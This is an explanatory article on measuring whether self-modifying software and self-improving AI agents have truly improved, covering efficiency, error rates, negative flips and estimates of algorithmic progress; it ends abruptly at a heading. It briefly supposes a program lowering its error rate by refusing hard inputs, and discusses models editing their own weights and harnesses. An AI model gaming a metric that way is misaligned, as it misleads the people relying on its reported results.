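# How to tell whether self-modifying software has improved: efficiency, error rates and performance across many domains

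## What counts as improvement when software changes itself

Self-modifying software changes its own code, settings or stored data, or the weights of a neural network it runs on (the numbers that hold what the network has learned). Examples include computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection and AI agents that edit the instructions and tools they use. Each change raises the question of whether the new version is better than the old one and should replace it. Measurement usually answers this for a program with one narrow job, but the question is harder for a program with many jobs, because a change can help with some of them and harm others.

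The idea of software that improves itself is about as old as the electronic computer. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine able to alter its own instructions would have a mechanism for learning, though one that "of course does not get us very far". In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a superior successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces concrete algorithms to 1987 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a system generates modified descendants of itself and evaluates them. Both Good's argument and Schmidhuber's algorithm depend on being able to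 tell which of two versions is better.

### Yampolskiy's definition

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used "improvement" in two senses. A program can become more efficient, solving the same problems faster or with less memory or other computing resources. The quality of its solutions can also improve, meaning that it makes fewer errors or finds closer approximations to the best possible solution. For example, a program that plans delivery routes has become more efficient if a new version returns the same routes in half the time. Its solutions have become better if its routes were 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible ones and are now only 2 per cent longer.

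For the second sense, Yampolskiy also requires that successive versions stay functionally equivalent. This condition makes sense if it means that they must do the same job and meet the same specification. If it meant that they must return the same output for every input, they would also make the same errors, and the error rate could never fall. Without the looser requirement, a program could lower its error rate by changing the job. For example, a translation program could make fewer mistakes by refusing long sentences, without getting any better at translation.

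Yampolskiy also distinguishes efficiency gains within one complexity class (a grouping of problems by how steeply the resources they need grow with input size) from gains that cross from one class to another. In practice, though, constant factors that the theory ignores can make an algorithm in a higher class more efficient than one in a lower class.

These measures suit an algorithm with a particular task. Yampolskiy warns that they do not carry over to general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, making it hard to defend calling the update an improvement. His example is a pair of programs, one better at chess and the other at poker. He suggests aiming for a higher degree of general intelligence, which something like an IQ test for machines might approximate.

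The same paper later makes a stronger claim, that no change is strictly an improvement and that every change trades a gain somewhere for a loss elsewhere. That goes too far, since a rewrite that halves a program's running time and leaves every output the same makes nothing worse for its users. But a change may still do harm where nobody was looking, and that is enough to make the problem serious.

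### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. The lowest, which he calls modification, changes the code but not the underlying algorithm. Its usual purpose is disguise, as when a company scrambles its program to make reverse engineering harder.

The middle level is improvement, or weak self-improvement. One example is genetic algorithms, which breed variants of a program's parameters and keep those that score best on a fixed measure. Returns tend to shrink quickly at this level. Yampolskiy gives the example of running an optimising compiler, a program that takes source code and produces a faster version of it, on its own source. The first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent (these figures are illustrative, not measured), and after a few more passes nothing changes. The faster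 compiler has the same optimisations as the original, so once it has applied them all to itself, it has nothing left to apply.

Recursive improvement, the highest level, requires each version to be better than its predecessor at producing later versions. Such a system could replace its algorithm with a quite different one more than once.

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a companion paper for a 2015 conference, Yampolskiy points out that the levels are nested, since recursive self-improvement is a kind of self-improvement, which is a kind of self-modification. He keeps them separate for convenience. The nested reading is more useful for judging a change, because nobody yet knows whether the change will help when the program makes it. "Self-modification" is therefore best used for any change a program makes to itself, whether good, bad or neutral.

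A system does not reach the highest level of self-improvement by buying hardware. Almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but in Yampolskiy's view, buying memory makes a system no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. A faster processor also speeds up the improver, the part of the system that proposes and makes changes, and a system that tries twice as many changes in a day will find more good ones. But the average gain per change tried stays the same, and the extra progress comes from the extra spending. The distinction holds only if one compares improvers on equal resources.

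In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical, but that is less clear now. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent research organisation METR, examines an AI developer whose staff use its models to build the next ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers remain in control, so the case fits what Yampolskiy called indirect recursive improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the inference. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement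 in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that some systems have become better at producing their own updates in limited settings, but that no published study yet establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### What a present-day system can change

Most current work concerns agents, systems in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools and reacting to the results. Ren and colleagues describe an agent by a pair, (θ, Σ). The first term, θ, stands for the weights of the model. The second, Σ, stands for everything that surrounds the model and turns it into an agent, which most engineers call the harness. It has four parts:

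- prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task;
- memory, meaning stored records and the rules for retrieving and updating them;
- tools, such as a search function or a program that runs tests;
- control logic, the code that decides what happens in which order and under what limits.

Self-modifying software varies in how much of itself it changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as an example of shallow change. Voyager writes small programs for tasks it has mastered and stores them in a library, but its model doesn't change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a deeper change, in which an agent can rewrite its entire source code, including the system prompt, the tools and the handling of context. The agent still cannot change a separate layer that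 calls the model, executes commands and records each run.

Software that changes its own weights normally does so through training, often on data it has produced itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked training and gave models of four sizes the same task and tools: direct access to their own weights, a set of graded answers and a limited number of test runs. Only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, produced an edit that raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems, by 6.6 percentage points. The smallest made no edit. The second smallest tried edits that left it unable to solve any problems, and withdrew them. The second largest submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

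The training procedure lies further back still. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, treat the research process as a target in its own right: a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms may end up changing how engineers train its successors.

The two surveys differ over what counts as self-improvement. Chen and colleagues include an agent that criticises and revises its own draft answer, although the benefit disappears when the task ends. Ren and colleagues count only durable changes to the weights or the harness, and exclude working notes and other temporary state. The stricter definition suits judging versions, because revising a draft improves the answer without producing a new version of the system to compare with the old one.

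### A running example

The incumbent is the version now in use, and a candidate is a modified version proposed to replace it. A domain is a family of tasks that testers score together, such as coding or translation. A system's performance profile is its score in each domain, along with the resources it used to obtain those scores. For example, an incumbent, A, might have three candidates to replace it. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

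| System | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incumbent) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 seconds |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 5 seconds |
| C | 83 | 71 | 61 | 10 seconds |
| D | 92 | 72 | 50 | 10 seconds |

B matches A's scores in every domain and takes half the time, which is Yampolskiy's first sense of improvement. C takes as long as A and scores higher in all three domains, which is his second sense. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry of the profile and strictly better on at least one; for time, "better" means lower. B and C both dominate A. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. Dominance lets us compare systems without deciding how many points of coding a point of translation is worth. Anyone who wants higher scores and shorter waits should prefer B or C to A, whatever they use the system for.

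Compared with A, D gains 12 points in coding and 2 in mathematics but loses 10 in translation, so neither dominates the other. A software company would probably choose D and a translation bureau would refuse it, and nothing in the table shows which of them is right.

Dominance also leaves B and C unranked against each other, since B is faster and C scores higher. Unranked pairs become more common as the profile grows. If a change were equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others, it would raise all three in one case out of eight. With twenty domains, the chance of raising every score would be about one in a million. Real changes don't fit these assumptions, but someone who tests across enough domains should still expect to see changes like D far more often than changes like C.

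Cases like D occur even between closely related domains. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a test with two secure-coding benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A harness that an existing method had tuned on one benchmark scored 39.3 on the other, compared with 42.9 for the untuned baseline. In the opposite direction, the scores were 36.7 and 46.7. The paper also presents a method that separates general fixes from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones. This method beat both baselines, scoring 57.1 and 70.0. The loss was therefore real, but it came from how the first method made its changes, whereas Yampolskiy's stronger statement would predict that it was unavoidable.

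Some researchers have in effect adopted dominance as their goal. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) found that changes to the harness alone could raise one model's score on a code-repair benchmark from 82 to 96 per cent, but that later changes for another type of task sharply lowered it. They ask that an agent improve on each new type of task without getting worse on earlier ones. These conditions cover only the types of task the agent has already met, and they leave out time and cost.

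### Better at what, at what cost, on what evidence

Anyone who claims that a candidate is an improvement has to answer three questions, and the first is what it is better at. In Chen and colleagues' definition, "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. Yampolskiy reports a formal version by Matt Mahoney, in which a goal is a function G that assigns a number to a program's output. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the goal G and the new one overtakes the old on G and does not fall behind again. The definition is clear, but it takes G as given, and choosing G is the hard part. We can use the definition to compare D with A only once somebody has supplied a G that turns coding, mathematics and translation into a single number.

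Even within a single domain, improvement can mean finding acceptable solutions more often or becoming able to solve tasks that were previously out of reach, a distinction Lu (2026) draws in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. Lu tested a program-repair agent over 36,864 paired runs. Counterexample feedback reduced the number of times the agent had to call the checker but did not change the set of tasks it could solve. A change in the agent's permissions added a new task, and a proof showed that no program allowed under the old permissions could have solved it. A higher coding score, such as D's 92, could reflect either kind of gain.

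Improvement also depends on how much time and computation a system uses. C dominates A only because both take 10 seconds; if C took 40, a user might reasonably prefer A despite its lower score. The timing of the computation matters too. Letting a model think longer adds computation to every answer, whereas an edit to the weights of the kind that Fan and colleagues describe takes a few hours on one graphics processor and adds no computation to later answers. That one-time work is easier to justify for a system that will handle a million tasks than for one that will handle a hundred.

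The numbers in the table are assumed to be true values, which nobody who evaluates real software has. On a test of 100 questions, C's lead in mathematics would be a single question. Fan and colleagues tested more carefully, comparing the original and the edited model on 490 problems that the model had not seen while making its edits, with eight answers to each. Their results still support a narrower claim than their abstract, which describes a model that "keeps getting better" over eight sessions. The Rio Times points out that five of the eight sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit. The other three produced gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the smallest of which was not statistically significant. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains are not cumulative. The work is a preprint on one family of models, and the newspaper found no independent replication.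 The result for the best edit is good evidence that one edited model beat the original at mathematics, but a user who needs translations would have to test those separately.

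## Measuring efficiency gains

Candidate B, which matches A's scores in half the time, is easy to confirm as an improvement because only the running time has changed. To measure such a gain, a tester keeps the task and required output constant, runs the current version and the candidate on the same inputs and machine, and compares the time, memory, energy or money each one uses. Testers normally report the result as a ratio, so a program that takes 5 seconds instead of 10 has a speed-up of 2×. Percentages are easy to misread, because a program that runs 23 per cent faster does 23 per cent more work in an hour but takes only about 19 per cent less time for each job.

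*Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an automated version of this procedure. A language model rewrites GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors, and an evaluator compares every rewrite with the same reference program. The evaluator checks that the new kernel compiles and returns correct results, then measures its speed-up. It also logs the hardware, which matters because a kernel that is faster on one chip may not be faster on another.

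### Constant factors and growth rates

A speed-up on a small input may not carry over to a large one. A constant-factor gain divides the running time by roughly the same number at every input size, but other changes reduce how quickly running time grows with input size, so the speed-up they give depends on the size tested.

Suppose the incumbent needs n² steps to process n records and a candidate needs 100 n log₂ n, where log₂ n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. The candidate's step count grows more slowly but has a constant factor of 100. The two need the same number of steps when n = 100 log₂ n, at about n = 996.

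| Records (n) | Incumbent: n² steps | Candidate: 100 n log₂ n steps | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,000 | Incumbent, by 6.6× |
| 996 | 992,000 | 992,000 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 13.3 million | Candidate, by 7.5× |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 2 billion | Candidate, by about 500× |

The incumbent is faster on 100 records and the candidate is faster on a million, so testers with different workloads could correctly choose different versions. Doubling the incumbent's speed would move the crossover to about 2,224 records, but no constant-factor speed-up can remove it. A claimed speed-up therefore means little without the input sizes used to measure it.

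### Checking that the output has not changed

The comparison also assumes that both programs do the same job, since a program can run faster by doing less. No tool can take any two programs and determine whether they always give the same output. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property of input-output behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does. Giving the same outputs as the incumbent is such a property.

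No checker can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. Given any program P and any input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns 0 if P finishes. Q is equivalent to a program that returns 0 immediately exactly when P finishes on x. A checker that could always compare two such programs could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program and input.

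Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Engineers can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, for example by turning one into the other through steps known to preserve behaviour. If both programs accept only finitely many inputs and always finish, engineers could in principle test every input. This soon becomes impractical. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

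Testers run the old and new programs on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Even if these match, the programs may behave differently on other inputs. A rewrite might run faster because it drops a check for empty files, and a test set without an empty file would not reveal this. In numerical programs, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, so testers accept small differences and have to decide how small. If they set the tolerance too loosely, they may record a gain in speed without noticing that the program has become less accurate.

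### Trading one resource for another

A candidate that produces the same outputs as the current version may use less of one resource but more of another. Consider a program that tells users whether a number below one billion is prime. It can try possible divisors, which takes almost no memory but up to about 31,600 divisions for each question. Or it can store a table with one bit for every number, which takes 125 megabytes but reduces each answer to a single look-up. Because neither version is better in both time and memory, efficiency has to be described as a profile with an entry for each resource.

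Processor time, memory and electricity all cost money, so an evaluator can combine them into one figure, the total cost of running a program. The ranking of two programs can then change when prices do. If a cloud provider cuts its rates, every program it hosts becomes cheaper to run without any of them improving.

AI developers make a similar trade on a larger scale with reasoning models, which produce long intermediate text before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though each answer costs substantially more. Measuring only training computation will therefore show a large efficiency gain, even though efficiency may have fallen for a customer who pays for millions of answers.

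### Why gains run out

Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler stops improving after a few passes. If we read his gains of 20 and 3 per cent as cuts in running time, the first two passes reduce it to 77.6 per cent of the original, with nearly all of the saving coming from the first. The process ends at a fixed point, a program that the optimiser returns unchanged. Ordinary compilers reach a fixed point almost at once, and the maintainers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this to test new versions. They have a new version compile itself twice in succession and treat any difference between the two results as a sign of a bug.

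A fixed point may not be the best possible program, since a programmer with a new idea might still halve the running time. But some problems limit how much a program can improve. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, so once a sorting program achieves that, no rewrite that still relies on comparisons can improve its worst-case growth rate.

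Human researchers' gains have also slowed. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers in the 1970s found better growth rates for 34 per cent of the algorithm families already known, and the share fell in later decades. The paper suggests that some algorithms may already have been optimal, or that the easy discoveries may already have been made, but it does not establish which.

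Some problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, in what is now called the speed-up theorem. The theorem covers speed-ups of any size chosen in advance, even exponential ones. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes T steps can be replaced by another program that takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

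Blum's speedup theorem is of little practical use for self-improving software. Blum constructed the problems it covers for the proof, and nobody has shown that everyday tasks behave like them. The speedup can also fail on finitely many inputs, which could include every input anyone will ever use. In 1971 Blum added that no general procedure can turn any program for a given function into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. There may therefore be no dependable way to find improvements to a program, even if it can be improved endlessly.

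### Measured gains on working software

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve code, has produced some of the best-known efficiency gains. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each result. It adds only correct, high-scoring programs to the database it draws on for later attempts. It also keeps some variety among them, for instance in program length, so that the highest scorer does not displace every other approach.

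*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports two efficiency gains in Google's software. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training the Gemini language models, which made the code that performs them 23 per cent faster on average than versions designed by human experts.

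The second figure describes one component, so the effect on a whole training run must be smaller. If the kernel took up a tenth of the training time, for example, a 23 per cent speed-up would shorten the run by less than 2 per cent. The first figure is small but applies to a very large fleet of machines. Both baselines were strong, since Google's engineers had good financial reasons to make the existing code fast.

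Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a much smaller program. In an internal test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about 52× by April 2026.

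These are the company's own figures, and the baseline is the code it gave the models. A 52-fold gain on that code does not imply a similar gain on production software that engineers have already tuned. Speed-ups also multiply, so a model that finds four successive improvements of about 2.7× each will reach 52×. A speed-up 17 times larger therefore does not mean that the later model is 17 times better at optimisation. Still, the goal and the checks stayed the same from one model to the next, so the rise is good evidence that the models improved at this particular task.

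### Training efficiency at a fixed level of ability

Two language models rarely give identical outputs, so researchers instead measure how much computation it takes to train a model to a given score, and how quickly that amount falls. If developers can reach last year's score with a sixth of the computation, efficiency has grown by 6× in a year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better training data.

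Their estimates differ enormously. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the computation used to train it, k is the ability gained from extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 0.168, and estimated Δb at 0.297 a year. The result is about 6× a year.

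Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences in its value change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several ability levels, the author found each model that reached it with less training computation than any before, and drew a line through those models. The median slope implied progress of 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gave about 60×. The author expected progress of 20× over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

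The slopes for individual ability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. The critic also blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation, but withdrew this objection after the author removed both and still obtained 16× and 44×. The objection about the spread still stands because some lines pass through only two or three record-setting models.

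The two studies' estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how efficiently a developer can match an ability that another has already reached. That developer can train on a stronger model's output, a shortcut called distillation, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the error bars of published estimates for initial training range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess, including later stages of training, is around 10×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. The evidence supports an estimate of "several times a year", but not much more precision.

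### Why the answer depends on scale and on the target

Ho and colleagues' formula is based on treating an improvement in algorithms as a constant-factor gain, equally valuable at every scale. They acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it by training small models with older and newer methods. Most of the changes they examined gave constant-factor gains of less than 2× each. The changes also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×.

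One change affected the growth rate: the transformer replaced the LSTM, a type of neural network that many language models used before 2017. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012 by extrapolating to the training budget that the trend among notable models implies for 2023. Two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, supplied a factor of about 1,300. In a small training run, the total could be as low as 20×. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the growth rates might change over that range.

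Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate sensitive to the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more computation each year. These models use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows even without new inventions, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get larger.

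The measured gain also depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study that found a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network. An easier target would have made better algorithms look less important, since early methods could have reached it with a little more computation. With a harder target, early methods might have needed an impossibly large amount, and nearly all the progress would have seemed to come from better algorithms.

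### Cheaper scores and costlier records

For users, the price of running a finished model matters more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with the prices providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The rate varied by benchmark and score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. For software engineering, the data were so sparse that the error range included a rise in price.

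Falling prices overstate the improvement in the software, because hardware also became cheaper and competition cut profit margins. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so there is less room for large mark-ups. After they also adjusted for hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about 3× a year.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year. This is compatible with the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, because a higher score can require much more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old record now costs a tenth as much.

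Some of the apparent progress in scores may reflect higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for price among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly rate of improvement fell by about half. But the same adjustment made no difference among the seven record-setting models, and with so few models, both results are uncertain. The researchers recommend that evaluators publish the cost of a test along with the score.

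The line between efficiency and quality is partly a matter of definition. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts a model that writes better code at the same cost as more efficient, and reserves "capability" for the share of tasks a model can do at all. This suits his model of whether AI-led research could accelerate itself, in which uncertainty about efficiency affects the answer more than any other input. But it requires him to assume that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so that doing a job outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately for less. That may be reasonable for routine code, but it is harder to accept for a medical translation, because many cheap drafts with the same mistake cannot replace one correct version.

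## Measuring error rates and solution quality

When a candidate gives different answers from the incumbent, testers must check whether the new answers are better. The simplest measure is the error rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of tasks. A translation program that gets 8 sentences wrong out of 200 has an error rate of 4 per cent. That figure doesn't show which sentences it got wrong, how much harm the mistakes would do, or whether the program would repeat them. The rate also depends on the choice of sentences, since adding easy ones lowers it even if the program hasn't changed.

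Some answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. When the aim is to minimise a quantity, such as distance, computer scientists use the approximation ratio, which is the value of the program's solution divided by the lowest possible value. A delivery program whose routes are 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible has a ratio of 1.05. Theorists usually state the ratio for the worst possible input, while users mostly notice the average, and a rewrite can improve one and worsen the other. For large problems, the best solution may be unknown. Testers can still compare two versions on the same problem, because the lowest possible value cancels out when one ratio is divided by the other. If the incumbent's route is 105 kilometres long and the candidate's is 102, the candidate's is about 3 per cent shorter. But without knowing the shortest route, testers cannot tell how much more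 the candidate could improve.

Software that gives different answers on different attempts also needs a measure of reliability. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real programs. One agent solved an average of 34.4 per cent of the tasks with a single attempt at each. The researchers estimated that, given five attempts, it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5 per cent every time (pass^5). Pass@5 is the more useful measure when someone can check every answer and keep a good one, and pass^5 when the agent will work unsupervised.

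If the agent's chance of success had been 34.4 per cent on every task, it would have solved about 88 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1 per cent all five times. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly always and others almost never, a difference that an average success rate doesn't show.

The required reliability can also change the ranking of two systems. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each model attempted 69 long programming tasks four times. Claude Fable 5.1 had an average success rate of 17.8 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. But Argon solved 19 tasks (27.5 per cent) at least once, while Fable solved 17 (24.6 per cent). Fable therefore has no lead by this second measure, though a difference of two tasks is too small to establish that Argon is better.

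### Tasks gained and lost

Suppose the incumbent solves 80 of 100 tasks and two candidates, E and F, each solve 82. E solves everything the incumbent did and two more. F solves all 20 tasks the incumbent failed but fails 18 that the incumbent solved. To see the difference, a tester has to run the incumbent and each candidate on the same tasks and, for each candidate, sort the results into a two-by-two table by whether each version solved the task.

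| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | Kept: 80 with E, 62 with F | Lost: 0 with E, 18 with F |
| Incumbent fails | Gained: 2 with E, 20 with F | Still unsolved: 18 with E, 0 with F |

The change in the total score is the number of tasks gained minus the number lost, which is 2 for both candidates, E and F. The totals cannot distinguish them, so a tester has to keep the result of every task. Significance tests on paired results also use the counts of gained and lost tasks.

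Researchers call a lost task a negative flip. Most of the studies below divide the number of negative flips by the number of tasks the old version got right, so F's negative flip rate is 18 out of 80, or 22.5 per cent. Dividing by all 100 tasks would give 18 per cent. Readers need to know which denominator a study uses, especially when the old version got few tasks right.

### Flips after language-model updates

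Real updates to language models often look more like F than E. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models on six benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Qwen2.5 solved 125. Its successor, Qwen3, failed 15 of those but solved about 17 that Qwen2.5 had failed, so the score rose by only 1.2 percentage points. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong, yet its overall accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

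The negative flip rate was 2.6 per cent for the Qwen update on school-level mathematics and 55.2 per cent for Mistral's update from version 0.2 to 0.3 on a harder mathematics set. Mistral's overall accuracy on the harder set still rose by 1.8 points, but a user who had checked that the old model could solve a particular problem had little reason to assume that the new one could.

Sheng and Lu took a single answer from each model, so some of the flips may have been due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model every question ten times. Qwen 3's accuracy on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions was 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. By Cacioli's test, Qwen 3 was reliably better on 15.3 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7 per cent.

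The test applies the same margin of error to every question, so it counts a change from five right answers in ten to seven as reliable, though chance could easily produce it. But 84 per cent of the changes it found were shifts of at least four answers in ten, and the median shift was nine in ten, so chance cannot explain most of them. Cacioli also reports that scoring one answer per question missed 42 per cent of the real changes in a pair of Llama models, but the paper gives conflicting totals for that pair, so this percentage is less dependable than the Qwen results.

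These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) included Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the model. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the assessors from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent under one prompt and raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent under another.

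The update made one product worse and another better, even though both did the same job. A self-modifying agent that replaces its model but keeps its harness could also get worse, because it may have tuned its prompts to the old model's behavior. It therefore has to test the new model and the harness together.

### Backward compatibility

An update is backward compatible if whatever worked before still works. Engineers can measure this as the share of tasks solved by the old version that the new version still solves, which is 100 per cent for E and 77.5 per cent for F. Backward compatibility matters because people and other programs adapt to the old version. A translator who has learned that a program handles contracts well will stop checking contracts, and a new mistake there may do more harm than an old one that everybody knows about.

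*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) examined the effect of replacing BM25, a long-established keyword search method, with neural search methods. BM25 found a relevant passage for 306 of 648 questions about finance. One neural replacement found a relevant passage for 184 of the questions on which BM25 had failed, but failed on 28 of the 306 on which BM25 had succeeded. Adjusting only BM25's settings lost between 2 and 4 of those 306.

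A lenient definition of success can make an update look more compatible than its users will find it. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require several passages, the new methods failed on about 2 per cent of the questions on which BM25 had succeeded when retrieving one relevant passage was enough. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage, that share rose to between 12 and 17 per cent.

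Preventing losses can add work or reduce the overall gain. Irankhah and Arif avoided all losses by keeping the results of both search methods, but the system then had to handle up to twice as many passages. On another question set, merging the two lists without lengthening them cut one method's losses from 97 to 23, but also reduced its net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In three examples, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, but they had chosen the warning signals after seeing the results.

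Developers can also build compatibility into training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. It preserves the margin by which the old model scored the right answer above the others, but the new model may learn the new categories less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that limited the negative flip rate to zero or a small fixed value during training. A limit of zero would rule out a candidate that gained 20 tasks and lost one. That may be right for software that controls a pacemaker, but it would slow the improvement of most other programs.

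Losses can also build up over a series of changes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of requests on 542 programming tasks. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 per cent of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of up to 20 requests. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that already worked. Another language model assigned the causes, so the exact share of failures due to each cause is uncertain. In both studies the models were writing programs for someone else, but an agent that repeatedly edits its own harness is doing much the same work.

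### Errors of unequal weight

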